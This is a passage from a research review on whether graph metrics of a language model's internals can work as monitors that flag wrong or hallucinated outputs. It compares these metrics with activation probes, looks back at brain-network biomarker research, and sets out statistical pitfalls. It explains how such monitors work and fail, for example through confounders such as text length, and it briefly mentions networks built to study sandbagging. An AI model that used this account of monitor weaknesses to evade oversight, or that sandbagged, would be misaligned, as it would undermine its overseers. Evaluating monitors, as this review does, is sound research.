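$$\text{base:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z \qquad\qquad \text{full:}\quad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot z + \gamma \cdot m$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the answer is wrong, $z$ is a list of signals that take little compute, and $m$ is the list of graph metrics. The signals in $z$ should include the probability of the top token, the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens), the length of the text, the difficulty of the question, and the score of an activation probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Graph size also belongs in $z$, even though measuring it requires building the graph, because otherwise a gain could come from the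 number of nodes rather than how they connect.

The researcher first splits the data by question, so that no question appears in both training and test data. The probe needs its own training examples, because it would look too accurate on examples it had learned from, and the base model would then rely on it too heavily. Next, the researcher fits both models on the remaining training examples, tunes them with equal effort, and measures both on the held-out questions. The difference in AUROC, which would be zero in the example above, is what the graph metrics add. Resampling the test questions many times and recomputing the difference gives its margin of error.

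Question difficulty is hard to measure, so a matched design holds it constant. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one of about the same length. The result is the share of pairs in which the metric gives the wrong answer the higher error score, with 50% expected by chance. A metric that only tracks question difficulty can't do better than chance, because both answers in a pair come from the same question.

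Matched pairs could be easy to produce for arithmetic. Llama solved about half of Zhao and colleagues' 10,000 ten-operator expressions, so two samples per expression would yield up to about 5,000 pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The actual number would be lower, because Llama gets some expressions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. The pairs would leave out those very easy and very hard expressions, so the result wouldn't show how a monitor performs on ordinary traffic.

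A monitor may legitimately flag an answer because the question was hard. The nested comparison shows whether graph metrics help it do so better than signals that take less compute. Matched pairs are the better test of the scientific claim that faulty computations have a different shape.

### What the attribution-graph studies compared against

Two of Zhao and colleagues' metrics, top-token probability and entropy, measure the model's confidence. On their own, they reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.62 on the three tasks. Without them and the node counts, the arithmetic classifier still reached 0.896. So, at least on arithmetic, the other metrics contain information that the model's confidence doesn't. However, removing the node counts doesn't fully remove information about graph size, because the remaining metrics include the number of edges and a histogram of active features by layer.

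The test that left out density, centrality and path length is a nested comparison, with the other two families of metrics as the base. Adding these topological metrics lowered FPR@95 by only about 2 percentage points. Replacing gradient boosting with a random forest, which added no new information, lowered it by another 6.5 points, about three times as much.

Neither the base nor the full model included step length or step type. This could matter on GSM8K, where the labeling model was instructed to mark introductory phrases and accurate restatements of the problem as correct. If such filler made up 30% of correct steps, a metric that only separated filler from calculation would have an AUROC of 0.65.

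The activation probes in this study performed surprisingly badly, with AUROCs between 0.529 and 0.560. Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on the average activation over all tokens in a step, and chose the layer that worked best on a small validation set. For both kinds of probe, on the Boolean problems and GSM8K, this was layer 0, which holds the token embeddings, the model's fixed representations of individual tokens. The average of these embeddings contains information about which words are in a step, but not about what the model computed from them.

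This could mean that Llama's activations contain little information about errors, but it seems at least as likely that the probes were poorly trained. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, while the Boolean training data had only about 200 wrong steps. Choosing a layer on so little data is also unreliable. With 20 wrong steps in a validation set, a useless probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.065, and none of the probes beat guessing by that much. The fingerprint has far fewer numbers than an activation, which makes it easier to learn from when errors are rare, but compressing the activations could give the same practical advantage.

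Guo and colleagues' only baseline is the model's own yes-or-no judgment of its answer, which is even weaker. On a different task, questions about movies, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (the CHARM paper) reports an AUROC of 0.62 for a similar self-judgment and 0.77 for an activation probe. A detector that beats self-judgment might therefore still not beat a probe.

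### How probes and attention graphs compare

The CHARM paper has the most useful comparison, because it tests probes, attention graphs and a combination of the two on the same data. In its attention graphs, an edge links two tokens if the attention from one to the other is high enough in at least one attention head. These graphs take much less compute to build than attribution graphs, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. CHARM can score each token or the whole answer.

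The definition of hallucination differs between the five datasets. In NQ (questions about a document) and CNN (news summaries), a hallucination is a part of the output that is wrong even though the source contains the correct facts, and the detector scores each token. In the other three, it is a wrong answer to a question about movies, a question about whom a pronoun refers to (WinoBias), or an arithmetic problem (Math). Llama 2 7B generated the outputs for NQ and CNN, and Mistral 7B generated the rest. The table gives AUROCs.

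| Dataset | Output probabilities | Best activation probe | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| Math | 0.545 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.808 |

The probes did far better in this study than in Zhao and colleagues', including on Math. The researchers in this study tuned which token the probe read and how strongly to penalize large weights. They also scored whole answers, and errors were much more common, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a well-trained probe might match the attribution-graph classifier on GSM8K.

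A metric shouldn't be judged only by its own score. On WinoBias, attention alone did worse than the probe, but the two together did slightly better than either. On NQ and CNN, adding activations made the detector worse, presumably because it learned chance patterns in the training data. A nested comparison therefore has to test both models on new data.

A version of CHARM trained without edges, the connections between tokens, reached 0.806 on Math, against 0.817 for the best comparable version with edges. Most of the improvement over the probe's 0.781 therefore came from a more flexible classifier and more input data, and only about 0.011 came from the edges.

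The edges mattered more on CNN, where removing them lowered AUROC from 0.754 to 0.708. But this also removed the attention weights between tokens, which may be informative even without analyzing the graph's shape. Lookback Lens, an older detector, measures how much each attention head attends to the source compared with the answer so far, and feeds these ratios into a logistic regression. It reached 0.744 on CNN, only 0.010 below the graph network.

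Lookback Lens scored 0.719 with its original settings. Tuning one parameter, the penalty on large weights, closed most of the gap to CHARM. Comparing CHARM with untuned baselines would have made the graph's benefit look more than three times as large.

None of these signals transferred well between datasets. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, CHARM scored 0.641, the probe 0.634 and Lookback Lens 0.686. In the other direction, they scored 0.655, 0.638 and 0.620. These scores are 0.06 to 0.12 lower than when the signals were trained on the same dataset they were tested on, although both datasets concern the same kind of hallucination in the same model.

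### Measuring the topology of attention

Two other detectors use topology, the mathematics of how things connect. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev et al., 2025) presents TOHA, which measures how strongly attention connects an answer to its prompt. For one attention head, the distance between two tokens is one minus the attention between them. TOHA finds the links with the smallest total distance that connect every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, and divides that total by the number of answer tokens.

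Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first attends to a prompt token with weight 0.7, and the second attends to the first with weight 0.6. The links have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is 0.35. With weights of 0.2 and 0.3 instead, the score would be 0.75, which suggests that the answer has little basis in the prompt. TOHA averages this score over at most ten heads, chosen with a small set of labeled examples. (Fifty were enough for good results.)

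Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA on questions about supplied texts and on summaries. With Mistral 7B, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. A score based on entropy, which takes almost no extra computation, reached 0.60 and 0.75 on the same two datasets. How much TOHA improves on entropy also depends on the model, as seen in the results on CoQA, a set of conversational questions.

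| Model | TOHA | Entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.92 | 0.66 | +0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.73 | +0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.85 | −0.06 |

TOHA's advantage nearly disappears or reverses on the two newest models, mainly because entropy works better there. On SQuAD, however, TOHA keeps a lead of 0.27 to 0.30 on those models. The main comparison doesn't include an activation probe trained on labeled answers, so it doesn't show whether TOHA would add anything to one.

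Bazarova and colleagues also replaced their score with one that measures the shortest set of links through the whole graph, regardless of which tokens belong to the prompt. AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 in one model and 0.60 in the other. On MS MARCO, a set of longer questions and answers, it fell to 0.37 and 0.38, worse than guessing. The overall shape of the graph was therefore a poor substitute for the connection between answer and prompt, which Lookback Lens also relies on.

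In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) track how the shape of the attention graph changes from layer to layer. They average the attention heads in each layer, keep the strongest 10% of links and look for loops, such as three tokens that are all linked to one another. A technique called zigzag persistence records the layers at which each loop appears and disappears. They hypothesize that true statements produce stable loops and hallucinations produce many short-lived ones. A random forest then uses a summary of these lifetimes to detect hallucinations.

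On FAVA, a set of encyclopedia-style passages with human labels, the paper's best method reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 with three models, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for an earlier attention score. These figures come from the best of several runs; the appendix gives averages over five runs of about 0.79. The difference between best and average matters more on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method's best run reached 0.730 and its average was 0.683, while a simpler method based on the eigenvalues of the attention graph reached 0.748.

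Text length is a particular problem for this approach. The number of independent loops in a graph is

$$\text{loops} = E - N + c$$

where $E$ is the number of edges, $N$ the number of nodes and $c$ the number of separate pieces. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of tokens, so the strongest 10% of links give 495 edges and, if the graph is in one piece, 396 loops. A text of 200 tokens has 1,990 edges and 1,791 loops. Doubling the length thus multiplies the loops by about 4.5, whatever the text says. HalluZig discards loops that last for fewer than five layers, so it doesn't simply count them all, but a longer text still has far more loops that could last.

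Longer passages are also more likely to contain a mistake. If every sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, 27% of three-sentence passages and 65% of ten-sentence passages would contain an error. Samaga and colleagues label whole passages and report no comparison with a classifier that uses only passage length.

The researchers found that a classifier trained on one model's attention also worked on another's, beating the earlier attention score by 3% and 7% in the two directions. They conclude that different models may show similar patterns when they hallucinate. But the human labels belong to fixed passages, so both models were given the same collection of texts, and a signal that came from length would transfer just as well.

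### What each signal costs

The model already computes output probabilities for every token, and calculating their entropy takes little extra work. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B multiplies 4,096 activations by 4,096 weights, about a two-millionth of the work the model does to process the token. Training the probe requires labeled examples, as does training a classifier on graph metrics.

Attention graphs need more resources, mainly memory. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, and each produces a million weights for a text of 1,000 tokens. Storing them all takes about 2 gigabytes, and the fastest implementations of attention never write them out. Once the weights are available, discarding weak links makes the graphs much smaller. On NQ, raising CHARM's cutoff from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the average graph from about 198,000 edges to 7,500 and the detector's memory use from 1,177 to 60 megabytes,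 with no loss of accuracy.

The detector itself then takes about a thousandth of a second. The CHARM paper also timed semantic entropy, a popular method that samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings differ. This method took 5.9 seconds per answer and reached an AUROC of 0.70 on Movies, below both CHARM and the activation probes. Bazarova and colleagues found that TOHA was about seven times as fast as a method that generates just one extra answer for comparison.

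Building an attribution graph requires trained transcoders. Zhao and colleagues trained one for each of Llama's 32 layers, with 131,072 features apiece, on 10 billion tokens of text. They used 32 H200 chips, a high-end data-center processor. A new model needs new transcoders, whereas a new probe takes minutes to train once the activations and labels exist.

Building each graph also takes a lot of compute. The transcoders allow up to 128 active features per layer, or 4,096 per token, so a text of 200 tokens can have more than 800,000. The software traced at most 4,096 of these features per graph, in batches of 16, so a single reasoning step could require up to 256 batches of backward passes through the model. The three datasets contain about 290,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes orders of magnitude more compute than methods based on outputs or activations, and they propose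 it as a scientific tool, not as a verifier for models in use.

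## How well have brain-network metrics held up as biomarkers?

Metrics that summarize the whole brain have held up poorly. Many neuroscientists came to accept that people whose brain networks have shorter paths are more intelligent, but the association disappeared in larger samples. Metrics of individual regions and of anatomical connections have done better, although their effects are small. The history of the path-length claim matters here because researchers now compute the same metrics on language models, and a 2026 paper cited the claim as the reason to look for a similar pattern in them.

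### The claim that intelligent brains have shorter paths

In 2009, researchers in Utrecht gave 19 healthy adults an IQ test and scanned them at rest with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. They divided each brain into about 9,500 small cubes and linked every pair of cubes whose activity correlated above a cutoff. They compared each brain graph's average path length with that of random graphs whose nodes had similar degrees. At the two highest cutoffs, people with relatively short paths tended to have higher IQs, with correlations of −0.54 and −0.57. Neither the clustering coefficient nor the number of connections showed such a relationship.

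A correlation of −0.57 would mean that path length accounts for about a third of the variation in IQ. With only 19 people, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to −0.81, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slight to very strong. The result still fitted the usual interpretation of short paths as a sign of fast communication. A 2012 study of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) also linked higher test scores to shorter paths and more clustering. By 2015, the review *Brain enhancement through cognitive training* had cited both results as evidence that graph metrics can distinguish people by intelligence.

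Pamplona, Santos Neto and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing the association between functional connectivity of the brain and intellectual performance*, tested 29 people in Brazil. At one of the two cutoffs that had given a significant correlation between IQ and path length in Utrecht, the correlation was again negative but not significant (p = 0.14). They also reported a new finding, that people with higher global efficiency scored better on verbal comprehension (r = 0.43, p = 0.02). But this was one of 15 correlations between three metrics and five test scores, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the 15 correlations were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

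A far larger study in 2018 used scans of 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans. The researchers built graphs of several sizes, from 100 nodes to more than 20,000, to check whether the result depended on how finely they divided the brain. Path length, efficiency and clustering never explained more than 1% of the variance in cognitive scores, and none of the associations was significant.

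Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, then analyzed four data sets in the same way, with more than 2,000 people in all. Their graphs had 376 brain regions as nodes. They estimated each person's general intelligence from a battery of tests and adjusted for age, sex, handedness, brain volume and head motion. The table gives the correlations between intelligence and three whole-brain metrics. (Small-world propensity is a relative of the small-world index that compares the graph with a regular lattice as well as with a random graph.)

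| Data set | People | Global efficiency | Clustering | Small-world propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project, all scans | 1,007 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ruhr University Bochum | 557 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Nathan Kline Institute, fastest scan | 385 | −0.05 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| University of Minnesota | 274 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Only the clustering correlation of 0.11 was significant. Some people had several scans, and when each recording and combination of recordings was counted separately, 3 of 30 correlations were significant, all for clustering. One of these, a correlation of 0.07, came from the first of two scans that Connectome Project participants had on the same day. The correlation fell to 0.03 in the second scan.

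The metrics may have failed because they fluctuate too much from day to day. When the same people returned on another day, the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for global efficiency and 0.30 for clustering, so less than half of the variance reflected stable differences between people. The metrics were very consistent within a single scan, which suggests that either resting brain activity or the scanning conditions had changed between days. Such noise weakens any real correlation, but a strong one would still be detectable in a sample this large. For global efficiency in the Connectome Project data, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.04, and correcting for the unreliability raises it only to about 0.06.

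Metzen and colleagues also looked for brain regions whose efficiency predicts intelligence. In each data set, they selected regions with a regression method that discards weak predictors, then tested those regions on the other three data sets. Each set of regions explained between 5% and 18% of the variance in intelligence in the data used to select it. Only one of the 12 tests on other data was significant. In that test, eight regions selected in the Connectome Project data explained 9% of the variance in the Minnesota data.

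Even this test was lenient, because the researchers carried over only the choice of regions and refitted the weights each time. For example, the 19 regions from the Nathan Kline data explained 11% of the variance in the Minnesota data, but 19 random predictors would explain about 7% in a sample of 274. No region appeared on all four lists, and lists from different recordings of the same people overlapped by at most 7%.

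### What does replicate

Regional metrics predicted intelligence much better than whole-brain metrics in a larger study led by M. Fiona Molloy and Chandra Sripada at the University of Michigan (Petrova, 2026, *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*). The team analyzed resting scans of 5,937 children aged 9 and 10, then repeated the analysis on 847 adults from the Human Connectome Project. None of the nine whole-brain metrics, including global efficiency and small-worldness, had a meaningful relationship with intelligence, and combining them all in one model didn't help. But 15 of the 16 regional metrics predicted intelligence in the children, and the patterns were largely the same in the adults.

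*Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks* (Hilger, Ekman and colleagues, 2017) found no association between intelligence and overall modularity in 309 people. The best predictor of intelligence was within-module degree, which measures how strongly a region connects to others in its own module. Higher values went with higher intelligence in some regions, such as the temporal poles, and with lower intelligence in others, such as the striatum. Averaging over the whole brain would cancel these effects out, which may explain the lack of an association with overall modularity.

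It is harder to explain why regional metrics replicated for Molloy's team but not for Metzen and colleagues. Sample size is one likely reason. Another is that Metzen and colleagues counted a result as replicated only if the same regions reappeared, which is a demanding test when neighboring regions carry similar information and the method may keep only one of them. *Intrinsic brain mapping of cognitive abilities*, which also compares several data sets, reports that the efficiency of certain frontal, parietal and sensorimotor regions was consistently related to reasoning.

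*Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* that supports the whole-brain view, finding that patterns of communication across the entire brain predict cognitive ability. The two findings may be compatible, because a model that learns a pattern over many connections can succeed where a single average fails. Similarly, the most accurate model from Molloy's team used all of the more than 87,000 connections individually, and the regional metrics retained only 36% to 39% of its predictive power.

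This is discouraging for attribution graphs, because most of the proposed structural metrics, like the whole-brain ones, ignore what each node represents. Researchers can't simply switch to regional metrics. Everyone has a striatum, so its connections can be compared from person to person, but two prompts may activate almost entirely different features.

Anatomical networks, which trace bundles of nerve fibers instead of correlated activity, have a better record. In *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2009) divided 79 young adults into a group of 37 with high IQs and a group of 42 with more typical ones. The high-IQ group had shorter paths, averaging 2.76 steps against 2.85 (p = 0.004). But their networks also had more connections, averaging 812 against 761, with about the same number of nodes. Both differences are about 0.7 standard deviations, so the extra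 connections alone could explain the shorter paths.

Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, have since tested anatomical networks in 38,824 people from three British cohorts. When they weighted each connection by the number of fiber paths that their software traced, people with higher average weights, efficiency and clustering scored higher on general intelligence in every cohort. The standardized effects ranged from 0.12 to 0.28. The associations of individual connections also recurred across cohorts and predicted intelligence in people whom the researchers had held back for testing. (These people came from the largest of the three cohorts, so this was less demanding than a test on an entirely new one.)

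Much of this seems to reflect brain size. The number of traced paths had a correlation of 0.80 with total brain volume, which has a correlation of about 0.3 with intelligence. When Buchanan and colleagues corrected the path counts for each region's volume, the average association between a region's local efficiency and intelligence fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They argue that a larger brain may really have more wiring capacity, so the correction could remove part of the effect they want to measure. They also found associations with two measures of fiber quality, which hardly depend on brain volume. Still, anyone using the network to predict intelligence would have to show that it adds information beyond brain volume, just as a graph-based monitor has to add information beyond text length.

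When the usual metrics fail, researchers can also invent new ones. *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the neighbor dispersion index, which is high if a region's neighbors have few neighbors in common. In 100 people, the index of one frontal region was related to reasoning ability, while the standard metrics for hubs were not. A second data set, of 198 people, confirmed which regions have high values. But it contained no cognitive tests, so the researchers couldn't check the link with reasoning, which most needed replication.

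### A small-world index for language models

Huang, Cao and colleagues reported in *Looking Inside LLMs* (October 2026) that language models with a more small-world organization reason better. They cite the 2012 EEG study, not the Utrecht one, as their motivation, and don't discuss the later failures to replicate in fMRI. Those failures don't refute their result, because a pattern that fails in brains could still hold in language models. But the brain research doesn't support it either, so the evidence for it has to come from their own experiments.

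Like the networks that Niyigaba and colleagues used to study sandbagging, their graph links attention heads that behave similarly. To build it, Huang and colleagues had each model answer 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of abstract reasoning. For every head and question, they averaged the head's query vectors (the part of its computation that determines what it attends to) over the answer. They then measured how closely each pair of heads varied together across the questions and kept the most similar 25% of pairs. Their small-world index is

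$$SWI = \frac{C}{C_{rand}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{rand}}$$

where $C$ is the clustering coefficient, $E$ is global efficiency, and the values in the denominators come from randomized graphs in which every head keeps its number of edges. To measure performance, they used the average loss per token of the correct answer, which is lower when the model considers that answer more likely. The table gives the results for the harder of the two levels of questions.

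| Model | Loss per token | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.281 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The two rankings agree perfectly, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The easier questions gave the same order. But the models are also in order of size, so anything that grows with the number of parameters would match too. Graph size is one candidate, since the largest model has 1,600 attention heads and the smallest has 512. The only two models of equal size, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B, had almost the same index on the harder questions. The difference was larger on the easier ones (1.59 against 1.38), but the standard deviations over three runs were 0.28 and 0.19.

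Huang and colleagues also examined one model, Pythia-6.9B, at seven stages of training, which kept the number of heads constant. Between the first and last stages, the index on the harder questions rose from 0.46 to 1.19 and the loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37. Model size can't explain these changes, but the index rose at every stage, so it tracks training time just as well as it tracks reasoning. A stronger test would compare models of the same size and amount of training that differ in how well they reason.

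The term "small-world" also fits these results only loosely. The smallest model and six of the seven training stages had an index below 1, which means that the product of clustering and efficiency was lower than in the randomized graphs. Huang and colleagues chose the 25% density after trying several, because it gave consistent comparisons between model families. They don't report the index at the other densities, so the result may depend on that choice. Density has affected results in brain research too. In *Revealing Structural Brain-Cognition Relationships in Children*, the correlation between IQ and one common metric changed direction with density.

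To find out whether the structure matters, the researchers ran a pruning test. Pruning here means deleting weights from the model, usually to save memory, rather than edges from a graph. They first divided the heads into communities. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the quarter of heads with the greatest effect on performance concentrated their connections in few communities, compared with 37% of the rest. These important heads also more often had a high share of their connections inside their own community (49% against 24%). "High" meant above the median of all heads, which should include about half of them, but the two percentages work out to only 30% of all heads. Many heads with exactly the median value could explain this.

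They then deleted half or 70% of each model's weights while sparing the layers and heads with this kind of connectivity. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they deleted half of Llama 3 8B's weights with a standard method called Wanda, perplexity was 11.9 with uniform deletion, 11.1 with the best rival way of distributing the deletions, and 10.1 with theirs. Their method performed best in all six models.

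This result is useful, but it is weaker evidence for the role of small-world structure than it appears. The method uses its scores twice, first to decide how much to delete from each layer and then to divide the deletions among the heads. When SparseGPT, another standard method, deleted 70% of the weights in Qwen3 8B, the full procedure reduced perplexity from 30.1 with uniform deletion to 20.1. Using only the layer scores gave 30.3, no better than uniform deletion, and using only the head scores gave 40.1, considerably worse. If well-connected heads were important in themselves, sparing them should have lowered perplexity.

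The advantage also depended on the questions used to build the graph. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the graphs for four models using three other sets of questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the rebuilt graphs gave perplexities between 105 and 111, compared with 107 for a rival method that doesn't use the graph. In Llama 3 8B, they gave perplexities between 40.8 and 42.6, compared with 40.4 for a rival method. All the results from the rebuilt graphs were still well below those for uniform deletion.

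Like the sandbagging networks, the index comes from hundreds of answers, so it can't flag individual outputs. At most, it could help compare models or track training progress.

### From healthy volunteers to patients

Diagnosis is closer to what a monitor does, because it has to distinguish malfunction from normal operation. Clinical researchers have compared the networks of patients and healthy controls for many disorders, but whether a metric is higher or lower in patients can depend on the method, even when the scans are the same. In the schizophrenia study by van den Heuvel and colleagues described earlier, patients had weaker correlations between regions but higher efficiency when all networks had the same density. If the networks had instead included every correlation above a fixed cutoff, patients would have had fewer edges, which tends to lower efficiency.

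Patients also differ from controls in ways that don't define the illness. *Graph metrics of structural brain networks in individuals with schizophrenia* (Yeo, Ryman and colleagues, 2016) points out that lower general cognitive ability is one of the most prominent features of schizophrenia. A metric related to cognitive ability could therefore distinguish patients from controls without measuring anything specific to the disorder.

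Head motion can also distort brain-network metrics. Even small movements in the scanner change the measured correlations between regions, and some people move more than others. In one of Metzen and colleagues' recordings, head motion had a correlation of −0.29 with intelligence. If motion also had a correlation of −0.38 with clustering, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.11 between clustering and intelligence, as large as any significant one in their study. Their results hardly changed when they adjusted for motion, so motion probably didn't cause them. But if patients move more than controls and researchers don't adjust for it, motion can create a difference in the metrics between the groups.

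The strength of this confounder is unpredictable. Motion and intelligence were almost unrelated in the Bochum sample (a correlation of −0.04). Among the Connectome Project participants, the correlation was about −0.10 on the first day of scanning and close to zero on the second. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of motion in every new data set.

Scanners and recruitment also differ between sites. Buchanan and colleagues found that density and connection strength differed between cohorts, which they attribute partly to the scanners. They kept the 1,071 most consistent connections in each cohort, but only 818 were the same in all three. The average association between a region's local efficiency and intelligence was about two to three times as strong in one cohort as in the others, possibly because its participants varied more in age.

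Such differences can make a useless metric look diagnostic. Suppose that hospital A scans 80 patients and 20 controls, hospital B scans 20 patients and 80 controls, and A's scanner always gives higher values for a metric unrelated to the disease. The metric's AUROC is 0.5 within each hospital but 0.80 on the pooled data, because the high values all come from the hospital with most of the patients. The same problem can affect a monitor for language models if most of the bad outputs in its training data come from one benchmark and most of the good ones from another.

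### Why a real difference may not identify individuals

A difference between groups can be genuine, replicate every time and still be of little use for diagnosis. Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width,

$$AUROC = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This gives the AUROC of 0.64 mentioned earlier for a medium effect, $d = 0.5$.

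With 100 patients and 100 healthy controls, a difference of this size would typically give a convincing p-value of about 0.0005. But a threshold halfway between the two averages would catch only 60% of patients and wrongly flag 40% of healthy people. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of patients would mean flagging 87% of healthy people. The p-value is evidence that the averages differ, and a larger sample would typically lower it without reducing the overlap between the groups.

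Correlations have the same limitation. A metric with a correlation of 0.18 with intelligence, the middle of the range Buchanan and colleagues found for fiber counts, would correctly identify the more intelligent of two random people about 56% of the time. The path lengths in Li and colleagues' study differed by about 0.66 standard deviations between the two IQ groups, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations.

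## How many examples does a trustworthy result need?

Measuring a monitor's AUROC to within about 0.03 typically takes several hundred bad outputs from unrelated prompts, however many good outputs there are. Showing that a graph metric works in general takes more examples, because it has to work across many tasks and models, and the published studies cover only a few of each. Small studies can mislead, as they did in brain research, where most were too small for the effects researchers were looking for and many impressive results disappeared in larger samples.

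### Why the number of errors matters most

The AUROC of 0.76 on Zhao and colleagues' Boolean steps comes from a test set with about 25,000 correct steps but, as noted earlier, only about 51 wrong ones. A standard formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, gives the standard error:

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_b - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_g - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_b \, n_g}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC, and $n_b$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of bad and good cases. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the chance that two random bad cases both score higher than a random good one, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ estimates the chance that a random bad case scores higher than two random good ones. For the Boolean test, the standard error is 0.039, which gives a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.84. This calculation treats the steps as independent.

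Almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 51 wrong steps, so adding a million correct ones would barely narrow the interval. A margin of ±0.05 would require about 120 wrong steps, and a margin of ±0.02 would require about 760. At an error rate of 0.2%, finding 760 wrong steps would mean labeling about 380,000 steps in total.

The same formula gives the intervals for other tests described earlier. The table's intervals are based on the assumptions that Zhao and colleagues also held back a fifth of GSM8K for testing, and that Damianos and colleagues used all 150 answers in their visual hallucination study as test cases.

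| Test | Cases in the rarer class | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean steps | 51 | 0.76 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Arithmetic steps | 370 | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| GSM8K steps | 115 | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Visual hallucination | 50 | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.77 |

All four intervals exclude 0.5, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance in the test data. On the Boolean problems, the interval for the best simpler score runs from 0.51 to 0.67, so the graph classifier probably beat it. But the interval is too wide to distinguish a mediocre detector from a fairly good one.

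FPR@95 is even less certain. Catching 95% of 51 wrong steps means catching 49, so the threshold depends on the third-lowest score among them. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with transcoders they had trained further on chat conversations. The Boolean AUROC hardly changed (0.759 to 0.760), but FPR@95 fell from 79% to 67%. On GSM8K, AUROC rose slightly, yet FPR@95 worsened from 80% to 83%. A few borderline steps could account for both changes in FPR@95.

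### Choosing the best of many metrics

A useless metric has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent useless metrics, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Real graph metrics overlap, which lowers this figure, but an analyst can try many of them. There are hundreds of centrality scores alone, and each can be computed at several pruning thresholds. If the researcher could also decide afterwards whether high or low values indicate an error, the best of 20 useless metrics would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.59 on the Boolean test set, which is about what the best simpler score achieved there.

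One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 metrics would need a p-value below 0.0025. Another is to choose the metric on one set of data and test only that metric on a second set.

Trying many versions of an analysis and publishing the best can produce a convincing result from data that contain no signal, just as trying many metrics can. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) used brain scans of a person looking at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other scanning session. This left nothing for a classifier to learn, so accuracy should have been 50%. Varoquaux then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, they scored between 44% and 52%. With only four sessions, one combination reached 71%.

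Most of these studies use cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. This keeps memorized training examples from inflating the measured accuracy, but an estimate from a small sample is still imprecise. Varoquaux found that with 100 examples, about one estimate in ten missed the true accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The spread of scores across the parts makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because the training sets overlap.

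Varoquaux also collected 642 published studies that made predictions from brain images. Their median sample size was 89, and the larger studies generally reported lower accuracy. Larger groups of patients tend to be more varied, which could make prediction harder. But accuracy estimates from small studies also vary more around the true value, and journals prefer to publish the high ones.

In 2021, Claas Flint and colleagues reproduced this pattern within a single collection of scans, so differences in the type of patient could not explain it. Their classifier distinguished people with depression from healthy people with 61% accuracy in the full sample of 1,868. When they drew small samples from the same collection, accuracy was as high as 95% with 20 people and 75% with 100. Using larger test sets mostly solved the problem.

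### Why the significant results were exaggerated

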